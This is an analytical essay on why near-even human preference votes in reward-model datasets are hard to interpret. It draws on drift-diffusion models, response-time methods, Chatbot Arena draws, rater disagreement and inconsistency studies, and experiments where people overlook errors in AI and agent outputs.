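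If the vote is even and the response times for both choices have the same distribution, the theorem implies that the average difference is zero, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call "revealed indifference". But raters who can't spot a wrong dose would produce the same data, because their perceived differences would vary evenly around zero even though the deliberative reward gap is large. The theorem is about the average perceived difference, which reflects deliberative reward only if raters notice what matters.

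Another of their results compares differences in value across pairs, assuming that the noise is symmetric and that the same function links perceived differences to response times for every pair. If people choose Z over X slowly and Z over Y quickly, X must be closer in value to Z, and therefore better than Y. They measure speed by a percentile of the response times for the winning choice. Which percentile they use depends on the vote. It is the 67th for a 60% vote and the 11th for a 90% vote. But suppose Z is a good medical answer, X contains a wrong dose that is easy to miss, and Y is correct but clumsy. Raters may choose Z over X slowly and Z over Y quickly, and the method would then rank the dangerous answer above the clumsy one.

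### Deciding when to give up

In the simplest drift-diffusion model, the barrier never moves. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015) explains that a fixed barrier is best for someone who knows how large the difference between the options is but not which option is better. If the tally is still near zero after a long time, such a person attributes this to bad luck and continues as if starting again.

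Raters rarely know in advance how much better one option is than the other. In Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki's model, the person learns this while deciding. A tally that stays near zero suggests that the options are almost equally good, so further thought is worth little and the barrier should fall. With the settings in their simulations, the barrier is approximately 10/(1 + t), where t is the time elapsed, so it falls from 10 to 5 after one unit of time and to 1 after nine. The model implies that slow decisions are less accurate on average if the person starts with correct expectations. Many experiments have found this pattern, which the fixed-barrier model does not explain.

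A rater who follows this strategy makes the same inference as a developer who treats slow answers as a sign of indifference. The inference is sound when the evidence is as clear as the rater expects. In a hidden pair, the evidence is weaker than the rater expects, so the rater may conclude too early that the answers are about equal.

The model also shows why decision times are hard to compare across kinds of task. People should spend longer choosing between two apartments than between two lunches with the same difference in value, because they expect apartments to differ more. Even within one kind of task, timing doesn't reveal how burdensome people find it to continue. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any barrier, rising or falling, would be optimal if that burden followed some particular pattern over time.

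### Times and gaze in the bar-comparison task

Xing also used the tilted-bar data to test how useful response times are. Tavares, Perona and Rangel, who published the data in 2017, had recorded how long each choice took and where the person looked. The gap between the bars ranged from −3 to 3 steps.

On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single label provided 0.33 bits of information about the signed gap, mostly about which bar was closer. It provided only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, compared with 0.035 bits from a single response time. Uncertainty about which of the four sizes was present can be as high as 2 bits, so one response time removes only a small part of it, but repeated measurements would remove more.

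These times roughly fit a drift-diffusion model with a fixed barrier. At the largest gap, Xing's pooled estimate of β implies log odds of about 3.4, and the model then predicts that a decision takes 55% as long as it does for a tie. The measured time was 64% as long. The two figures agree if people spent about 0.4 seconds of each trial seeing the bars and pressing the key.

People also tended to choose the bar they looked at longer. For a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of the gap. This resembles a default, but it is unclear whether gaze influences choice, because people may look longer at the bar they are already about to choose.

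Xing concludes that a developer can use response times to distinguish a near-tie from a large gap that raters failed to resolve. The bar data do not establish this, because every difference in angle was easy to see and the experiment included no large differences that were hard to see. The data show that people answer faster on larger gaps when all gaps are equally visible, as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

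### Training on response times

Several methods use response times to learn rewards more efficiently. The 2024 bandit study concerns a system that repeatedly asks a person to compare two options and must find the best one within a fixed amount of the person's time. If choices count as +1 for A and −1 for B, dividing the two drift-diffusion formulas gives

μ/a = average choice / average decision time.

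The system can therefore estimate preferences with ordinary linear regression. In simulations based on three existing datasets, adding response times reduced the share of runs in which the system picked the wrong option. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that this gain came from strong preferences and that the times added little when preferences were weak, as expected from the formulas.

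This calculation is sensitive to errors in the estimated time. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a more robust training loss. It starts from rough estimates of the reward and the expected time, then adjusts each label according to how far the actual time was from the expected one, so that small errors in the initial estimates have almost no effect on the learned reward. In theory, the error of ordinary training grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while this method's error grows only polynomially. The method also did better in experiments with synthetic and partly synthetic data, including comparisons of images.

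Both methods treat the barrier as the same for every comparison. Sawarni and colleagues also assume that all raters share one reward function, and note that in language tasks the time spent reading the options may depend on the text. When raters spend several minutes reading two long answers, differences in reading time due to length could easily be larger than differences in decision time.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these assumptions by using only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater. It trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to comparisons that the rater answered faster. With simulated response times, it matched an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the times made the results notably worse, so the benefit came from the times themselves.

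The method did not work when Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues tried it on real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. They concluded that response time was not a useful sign of preference strength in that dataset. They suggest that the raters' other tasks may have obscured the relationship, since the raters also had to state how strong their preference was, judge separate qualities and justify their answers.

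Four people judged each MultiPref pair. Training the reward model to give larger score gaps to pairs with more agreement raised its score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points. Using raters' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. But training on agreement treats a split vote as a sign of a small difference, so it may improve average accuracy while making the error worse on hidden pairs.

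### Close and hidden pairs can take equally long

Separating two parts of attention helps show what response times can distinguish. Let the drift be kΔ, where k is how quickly the rater's reading reveals the reward gap Δ. The log odds are then 2akΔ, so the attention multiplier, β = 2ak, depends on both how visible the difference is (k) and how much evidence the rater wants before answering (a).

The emails and medical answers from the earlier example could then look like this:

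| | Emails | Medical answers, careful rater | Medical answers, hasty rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap (Δ) | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Visibility (k) | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Barrier (a) | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Attention multiplier (β) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Votes for the better output | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Mean decision time | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.010 |

The careful rater splits their votes the same way on the emails and the medical answers, and takes the same average time on both. In the model, choices and times depend only on the barrier and the drift, which are the same in these two columns, so the full distribution of times is identical too. Even unlimited data on choices and times could not separate the close pair from the hidden one.

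The hasty rater does stand out, taking 1 second on average if the careful rater takes 100. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019) prove in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* that choices and times together determine both the drift and the barrier for a single pair, if the drift is not zero. A developer can therefore tell whether raters stopped early or gathered evidence for a long time but learned little. But the drift is the product of visibility and the reward gap, and the times can't separate the two.

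A fast, even split is therefore a warning that raters may not have looked, though it can have other causes. Two answers may be so alike that a glance is enough, or raters may recognize a very hard comparison and guess. In *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, Gonçalves (2024) models a person who spends time or effort gathering evidence about a problem, where noisier evidence means a more complex problem. In this model, more complex problems take longer if the person uses the same stopping rule for every problem. If the person can see the complexity in advance and adjusts to it, time first rises with complexity and then falls, so very easy and very hard problems both get quick answers.

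Guessing can be sensible when time is short. In one experiment in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016), the best strategy for participants was to guess immediately on hard trials and save their time for easier ones. Earlier studies that concluded people spend too long on hard trials had mixed hard and easy trials without marking them, so participants may have applied one rule to both.

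Fast unanimous votes are a bigger problem for methods that treat a faster choice as a sign of a stronger preference. In the hidden-error example, a rater with κ = 0.5 always picks the fluent answer without looking for the error. These votes would be quick and unanimous, which response-time methods treat as the strongest possible preference. A reward model trained on votes and response times could then become more confident in the flawed answer than one trained on votes alone.

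### Studies that vary difficulty separately

None of the reward-learning studies above made differences harder to see while keeping the reward gap fixed. An economic experiment, *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), came closer. Participants made decisions that affected their own and another person's payoffs. The group that had to work out the amounts as sums took longer than the group that saw them directly. People were also slowest when the model predicted that they would be indifferent. A slow response can therefore come from a small difference or from information that is hard to process.

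Chess provides evidence from outside the laboratory, because analysts can evaluate moves independently of what the player chose. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) separately measures a position's complexity, the gap in value between possible moves, and the time a player has left. Players with more time left decided more slowly and, for a given decision time, made better moves. Spending longer improved decisions when there was less uncertainty about the best move, but complexity harmed decisions even more when players took longer.

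These are correlations, and players may slow down for reasons that also affect their accuracy. In *Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues likewise found that changes in speed have no consistent relationship with accuracy in real-world settings. So a developer can't treat raters who happened to take longer as if someone had made them pay more attention.

### Changing attention at random

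A randomized experiment avoids this problem. Suppose a developer randomly divides raters into two groups that judge the same pair, and helps the second group to see the relevant differences. If the groups have attention multipliers β₁ and β₂ and the same default, their log odds differ by

ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ = (β₂ − β₁)Δ.

The default cancels out, so if the help raises β, the vote moves towards the better output, or stays where it was if the outputs are equally good. In the earlier example, a more polished format cut the safer medical answer's share of votes to 47.5%. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 would increase that share to 85% and show that the original majority was wrong.

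The kind of help matters, because just making raters more cautious wouldn't reveal which pair has the large gap. In the drift-diffusion model, more cautious raters have a higher barrier. Doubling the barrier doubles β for both the emails and the medical answers, so both votes move from 55% to 60%. The experiment would show only that neither pair is exactly equal.

Giving raters better information can distinguish hidden difficulty from indifference. If the second group receives a table of correct doses, the visibility of the medical difference might rise from 0.05 to 0.5, and 88% of raters would then choose the safer answer. The table would not affect the vote on the emails, which would stay at 55%. About 28 votes in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the change in the medical vote at the usual 5% significance level. Extra time could have a similar effect if raters used it to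 look up the dose rather than to reread the answers.

The calculation assumes that the help does not change the default. Under rational inattention it may, because raters who look more closely rely less on their prior expectations. Votes could then change even when the outputs are equally good. The developer can check for this by including pairs that differ only in format and seeing whether those votes change too.

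Higher pay is another way to vary attention, but its effect may be small. In Dean and Neligh's second experiment, a reward 19 times as large raised the log odds of a correct answer by only about half. If higher pay doesn't change a vote, the outputs may be equal, or the increase may have been too small to make raters look.

### Planted differences and expert judgments

To estimate a reward gap, a developer needs to know how strongly raters respond to a gap of known size. It can measure this by planting an error in a good answer, as companies already do with some of the questions they use to monitor raters. Suppose experts put the resulting gap at 2, and 60% of ordinary raters choose the correct version. With no default, the log odds of 0.41 imply a β of about 0.2. If 55% of raters choose the better answer in another pair with the same kind of error, the estimated gap is about 1, whereas the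 Bradley–Terry model would put it at 0.2.

This works only if planted errors are about as hard to see as natural ones. A difference in dose is easier to find when two answers are otherwise identical than when they were written separately. The planted pairs would then overstate raters' attention, and the developer would underestimate the gaps in ordinary pairs. Planting errors in separately written answers is more realistic, but it makes the true gap harder to establish.

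Experts can also re-judge a random sample of the pairs on which raters split almost evenly, with plenty of time and access to references but without seeing the original votes. If most of the experts independently choose the same output, the first raters probably missed something. If the experts also split evenly or find no difference, the two outputs are more likely to be close in quality, although experts can miss the same error or want different things from an answer. The sample should include some pairs with lopsided votes too, because raters who don't look closely can agree on the wrong answer.

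MultiPref would allow a rough version of this comparison, since workers with different levels of expertise judged the same pairs. But Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues used all four judgments to measure agreement and did not check the less expert judgments against the more expert ones. Xing leaves to future work experiments on how time, access to information and AI assistance affect raters' judgments.

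## What lies behind near-even votes in real data?

Raters can split evenly without overlooking any difference between the two outputs. The outputs may be equally good, or the raters may want different things from an answer. Some raters may have no settled preference, and a rater's judgment can change over time. Researchers have found evidence for most of these explanations in real datasets, though raters overlooking differences would explain some of that evidence just as well.

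### Equal answers

If a visitor to Chatbot Arena asks for the capital of France and both models answer "Paris", a draw is the right vote. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that many draws on the site come from questions like this. They sampled 3,000 text battles and had the language model GPT-4.1 rate each query from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. If 35% of other battles ended in a draw, about 48% of battles on queries rated 0 for difficulty would.

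If hidden difficulty explained the draws, hard queries should end in draws more often, because they tend to produce long, technical answers in which mistakes are easy to miss. Tang and colleagues found no such increase. Two correct answers to an easy factual question, on the other hand, are often equally good. Bakshi and colleagues found that voters call more ties between versions of one model. This also fits the view that tied answers are equally good, since such models are likely to write similar answers.

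However, GPT-4.1 rated how hard each query was to answer, which can differ from how hard the answers are to judge. A question about the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller is easy and objective, but a visitor who doesn't know the dose can't tell which of two confidently stated figures is right. It would help to compare the answers in drawn battles on easy questions. If they agree, they were probably equally good, but if they contradict each other, at least one is wrong and the visitor missed it.

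Tang and colleagues probably counted both ties and "both are bad" votes as draws. Draws made up 30% to 40% of each dataset, and in the Arena log that Chen and colleagues studied, ties (18.7%) and "both are bad" votes (17.0%) together made up 35.7%. A visitor who rejects two wrong answers has noticed their flaws, whereas a visitor who votes for a tie may have missed them.

Draws were almost unrelated to how close the two models' ratings were. They were slightly rarer only in the tenth of battles with the widest rating gaps, where the risk ratios were 0.89 to 0.96. The answers in drawn battles may still have been similar in quality, because a rating averages over many prompts, and a weak model can name the capital of France as well as a strong one. Two models with the same rating may also be good at different things, so one may answer a particular prompt much better than the other.

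A draw is therefore poor evidence of how two models compare overall. When Tang and colleagues ignored draws in four rating systems, predictions of later battles improved by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, while ignoring the same number of random battles had almost no effect. This result is not a reason to drop ties from a reward model's training, because a reward model scores individual answers. When two answers are equally good, a tie correctly indicates that they deserve the same score.

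### Raters who want different things

Suppose half the raters want long answers and half want short ones. For each rater, the reward gap is 4 in favor of the kind they prefer, so with β = 1 and no default they choose it 98% of the time. The pooled vote is 50%, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to this pair gives both answers the same score, although no rater is indifferent.

Asking the same raters again would show the difference. In this example, a rater makes the same choice both times in 96% of cases. If every rater chose at random between two equally good answers, the figure would be 50%.

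Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for real disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several judgments per pair. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness. A pair counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of their preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. At least one rater on each side had a strong preference in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

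Three of the researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
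| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. Many of the causes of disagreement support this. For example, if someone asks a chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one rater may want it to describe itself in character, while another wants it to act like a command line.

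But the researchers inferred these causes from the texts without asking the raters for their reasons. If the longer of two medical answers contains a wrong dose that the researchers also missed, they might classify the split as a disagreement about length. Raters who do not want to check the content may also judge by length because it is easy to see. Some may assume that a long answer is thorough, and others that a short one is to the point. The table is good evidence that divided pairs usually differ in style, but weaker evidence that style caused the division.

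Consistent repeat votes don't rule out hidden difficulty either. Suppose half of the raters are pharmacists who always spot a wrong dose, and the other half always choose the more polished answer, which here has the wrong dose. The vote is even and every rater repeats their choice, just as when raters have opposite tastes. Giving everyone a table of correct doses would separate the two cases, because the raters who chose the polished answer would change their votes, while raters who differ only in taste, such as whether they like short answers, would not.

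### How reward models combine opposing preferences

Who the rater is and what they want are examples of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as any information that affects a label but isn't given to the reward model. The paper proves that if raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an output wins against the alternatives.

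The Borda count ignores how much each person cares. To see this, add an answer of medium length to the earlier example and suppose that raters always choose the answer they value more:

| Answer | Value to raters who want detail | Value to raters who want brevity | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Medium | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Short | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The raters split evenly on all three pairs. For instance, the first group prefers the long answer to the medium one, and the second group prefers the medium one. So all three answers have the same Borda count and get the same score, although the medium answer is nearly ideal for everyone.

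If the medium answer were worth only 1 to each group, its average value would be the lowest of the three, but every vote would be the same. No method can determine from these comparisons alone whether the medium answer is the best compromise or the worst. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any deterministic method, even with unlimited comparisons. But if the hidden context only adds random variation of the same kind to every output's value, the Bradley–Terry ranking generally matches the ranking by average value.

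An even vote can also lead to unequal scores. Suppose the dataset includes a padded version of the long answer, which everyone considers slightly worse than the original. The long answer wins all of its comparisons with the padded one and half of the others, or 67% on average, while the short answer still wins 50%. The fitted gap between the long and short answers is about 0.53, as if 63% of raters preferred the long one, even though raters still split evenly between the two.

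Opposing preferences may matter most when one side has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most of its users are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which seriously harms the students who need it. Everyone in this example may understand both answers perfectly, so a vote that doesn't reflect the total benefit isn't necessarily a sign of inattention.

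Hidden context also includes mistakes and lapses of attention, so finding it does not identify the cause of a split. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output and estimates how much of the variation in scores depends on the output itself. They trained one version on a mixed dataset, where half of the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, without marking which criterion each label used. The estimate was 53% for the mixed dataset, compared with 89% for the helpfulness labels alone and 77% for the harmlessness labels alone. The lower estimate correctly showed that the data lacked some relevant information, but variation in raters' attention could produce a similar result.

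An ordinary reward model's scores often don't show that raters were divided. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the raters' combined scores in HelpSteer2. Its scores for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 when raters agreed, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and still 0.86 when most raters called a tie. A reward model learns from many pairs, so it may pick up a general preference for longer answers and apply it to pairs on which raters split. A developer who looks only at score gaps could therefore miss many near-even votes.

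### Raters with no settled preference

People often answer questions they have no opinion about. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave very different answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels also come from people who have no opinion on what they are asked.

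They distinguish two ways a preference can be unsettled. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to say something. A constructed preference is one a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone judging a chatbot's neutral reply to a political question might focus on its balance one day and its evasiveness the next. Constructed preferences still carry some information. A rater who picks A in 75% of situations has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be reasonable.

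To test whether a preference is settled, Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later, rewording it without changing its meaning, reversing the order of the two answers, and checking whether a rater's judgments on related items fit together. A person with a settled preference should usually pass all of these tests. None of them can detect that two raters interpret an instruction differently if each does so consistently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

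To apply the first test, they searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which someone gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only cases with large changes, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are in the dataset.

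These scores were also for single replies, and a person who uses a 100-point scale loosely may still choose consistently between two answers. Rational inattention would also predict the scores for "Hello", because nobody gains much by scoring a greeting carefully.

For the second test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and ignore the alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

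Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this difference to a constructed preference that depended on the wording. But the rater may have firmly objected to sabotaging reactors and not recognized the second request as sabotage, which takes some technical knowledge. Explaining both requests to the rater would help distinguish these possibilities. A rater who had missed the danger should then rate both requests as harmful, while one without a settled view might still waver.

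### Do inconsistent raters change the majority label?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The result comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing from the more consistent half of raters instead of all raters changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it for 11.

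These add up to 28 changes, close to 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the headline figure came from this count, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of labels. Removing a random half of the raters could also change some labels when opinion is nearly even, so a fair test would compare the two kinds of removal.

The measure of inconsistency is also indirect. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. A rater who carefully separates mild privacy requests from serious ones may therefore count as less consistent than a rater who gives all privacy prompts similar scores, even if the careful rater would give exactly the same scores again.

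The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages. The difference is a good reason not to assume that inconsistent ratings cancel out, but it does not show which half judged better. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or reweighting raters this way improves a reward model.

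They argue that inattention doesn't explain their findings, because the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items. It also varied with the wording and type of content. This is good evidence against simple carelessness. However, a rationally inattentive rater would also pass an obvious check and judge easy items well, while skimming items that take more effort. To rule out selective attention, researchers would have to make the difficult items easier to judge and see whether the inconsistency remained.

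### Standards that rise over time

Even settled raters may judge differently later. Arena voters grew more likely over time to reject both answers, even from unchanged models. Chen and colleagues found this trend within individual voters, so the arrival of more demanding people does not seem to fully explain it. Among 24,508 voter identifiers active for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. People who arrived later were also more likely to reject both answers in their first recorded vote. The identifiers come from network addresses, so some may cover several people.

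Voters may have raised their standards as AI improved, or they may have started reading more closely and noticing more flaws. Chen and colleagues point out that the votes are not enough to tell these causes apart, but the decisive votes offer a clue. If closer reading had raised the attention multiplier β, the stronger model should have won a larger share of them. Its share did not change over seven months of 2024 (95% confidence interval of about ±2 points). This fits higher standards better than closer reading, unless voters noticed additional flaws equally often in both answers.

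Higher standards among raters can make a vote look closer without changing which answer people prefer. Suppose the stronger model wins two thirds of decisive votes and a developer counts every other vote as half a win for each side. If decisive votes fall from 64% to 50% of the total, roughly the change seen in 2024, the stronger model's share falls from 61% to 58%, and the Bradley–Terry score gap shrinks by about a fifth. The share of ordinary ties stayed flat in 2024 while rejections of both answers rose, so developers can avoid this problem by recording the two separately.

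The trend was similar across models, so Chen and colleagues could correct for it. They estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include a given model, then subtracted it from that model's results. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

### A proposal about raters' working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress or distress at work could also change what raters prefer. They propose that people who spend long periods reading about abuse or self-harm may come to favor replies that offer immediate comfort and acceptance. They present no data from raters to support this hypothesis. The evidence they cite for psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they note that little is known about strain among people who compare model outputs.

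They use an invented example to show how such an effect could reach a reward model. If 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain raises a comforting reply's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, an even vote becomes 53% to 47% in that reply's favor. The fitted gap between the two replies' scores rises from zero to about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this gap.

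The reverse is also possible. If 60% of raters choose A at the start of a shift and 40% do at the end, the pooled vote may be evenly split even though neither group's was. Ordinary tiredness should affect votes differently from the distress effect that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose. Tired raters with no default choice would pay less attention, so their votes should move towards an even split on all kinds of content. Distressed raters should move towards comforting replies, mainly on emotional prompts.

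According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, their hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions. Their proposed pilot study would measure the style of several models' replies. It could show whether their measures of comforting language work, but not whether raters' working conditions caused that language.

### What should a dataset record?

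Two experiments would separate many of these explanations. One asks the same rater to judge the same pair again, and the other gives raters the facts they need to judge the outputs. For an even vote, the expected results are:

| Explanation | Same rater judges the pair again | Raters receive the relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs are equal | Same choice about half the time | Vote stays even |
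| All raters tend to miss a difference | Same choice about half the time | Vote moves towards the better output |
| Some raters see a difference that others miss | Same choice most of the time | Vote moves towards the better output |
| Raters want different things | Same choice most of the time | Vote stays roughly even |
| Raters have no settled preference | Choice varies, often with the wording | Choices may still vary |
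| Raters' judgment changes over time | Choice depends on when they judge | Depends on what changed |

Repeat judgments require the dataset to identify each rater, at least with an anonymous code. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people do not just remember their answers. They suggest 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the standard error is about 11 percentage points for someone who chooses at random. Twenty repeats are enough to distinguish that person from someone who repeats 96% of their choices, but not to detect small differences in consistency.

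Asking raters for their reasons would help distinguish a preference for brevity from a missed error. People may not know why they chose an answer, so recording what they checked is also useful. If two answers give different doses and a rater writes "I prefer the shorter answer" without looking up either dose, the rater has not shown that the doses are equally safe. Collecting reasons added only about 9% to the time per comparison in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues.

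The response options matter too. "About equal" and "I can't tell" have different implications for training, but many interfaces offer neither or combine them in one button. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people to choose between the answers and, separately, to say whether each one is acceptable. This would show whether a person who rejects both answers still prefers one of them.

Timestamps let developers look for changes within a shift or over several months. They are more useful if developers also record breaks, earlier tasks and changes to the instructions, and include some of the same pairs in every period. They can also give approximate response times, which may help identify raters who barely looked at the responses.

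Developers should also keep the individual labels, because a majority label does not show how divided the raters were. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement. Zhang and colleagues could study those pairs only because the dataset's creators helped them recover and release the individual ratings.

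## What do raters miss, and what do models learn from it?

To prove that raters overlooked something, researchers need experts or software to check the outputs independently, because votes alone don't show what there was to find. Several studies since 2023 have included such a check, and in each, people missed a large share of the problems.

### Factual errors and a confident tone

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared overall quality ratings with specific errors. The researchers collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. Another group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall scores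 most. Factual errors and details that misrepresented the request lowered them much less.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers also missed most factual errors when their task was to look for them, which suggests that people not caring much about accuracy in a product description may not be the whole explanation. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, and then checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

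| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every answer the crowdworkers flagged was wrong, they found only about a fifth of the faulty answers in the ordinary group and less than a tenth in the assertive group. These figures are rough, because the researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind, so their error rates could be off by around ten percentage points. They were also testing their own hypothesis. The crowdworkers' figures combine several ratings of each answer, so an error that only one person noticed might not be counted.

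The crowdworkers were not simply careless. In the first experiment, some pairs included an answer to a different prompt, and raters scored it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. The instructions told raters to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than three minutes reading both answers and checking them for every kind of error.

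### Small errors in an agent's work

Recent studies have looked at people who check the work of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks such as searching websites or writing a program. These people usually judge one result rather than compare two, but like raters they must decide how much of a long text to verify.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them went on to find the right answer. On another task, a participant believed a log that listed three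 items in a shopping cart, although the browser showed only two.

In the third study, participants judged whether an agent's answers to research questions were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per question and unrestricted use of a web browser. The reported results imply that they accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with the standard display, and the same number with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Their average confidence in these mistaken judgments rose from 3.6 with the standard display to 4.8 with the new one, on a seven-point scale. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

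Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. In the second study, several people said they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. Judging whether a plan is sensible takes much less effort than checking whether the agent carried out each step correctly.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar mistakes in programming. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the programs. In two of the tasks, the agent's program passed the automatic checks but had a silent defect. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. The instructions warned participants that passing the checks did not guarantee a correct program.

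Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did more than run the required checks. In 23 cases, however, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. A participant could expose the refund error by testing a charge followed by an equal refund and seeing that the balance was not zero. Participants produced evidence of this kind in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realize what it meant.

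### How people ration their checking

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about when they check its work. The users said it depended on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the system. One would not use an AI's output directly for a high-priority task but readily accepted it for minor ones. Another said of getting a run of good results, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

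Rational inattention predicts both habits, since checking is worth less when mistakes matter less to the checker or seem rarer. One participant in the programming experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not seem to need much effort. A paid rater could reasonably feel the same about a medical answer that none of their own patients will read.

But people don't always choose to check less. One interviewee said of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another recognized the problem only after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People who don't notice that they have stopped checking may not start again when the stakes rise, so their attention may respond to incentives less than rational inattention theory assumes.

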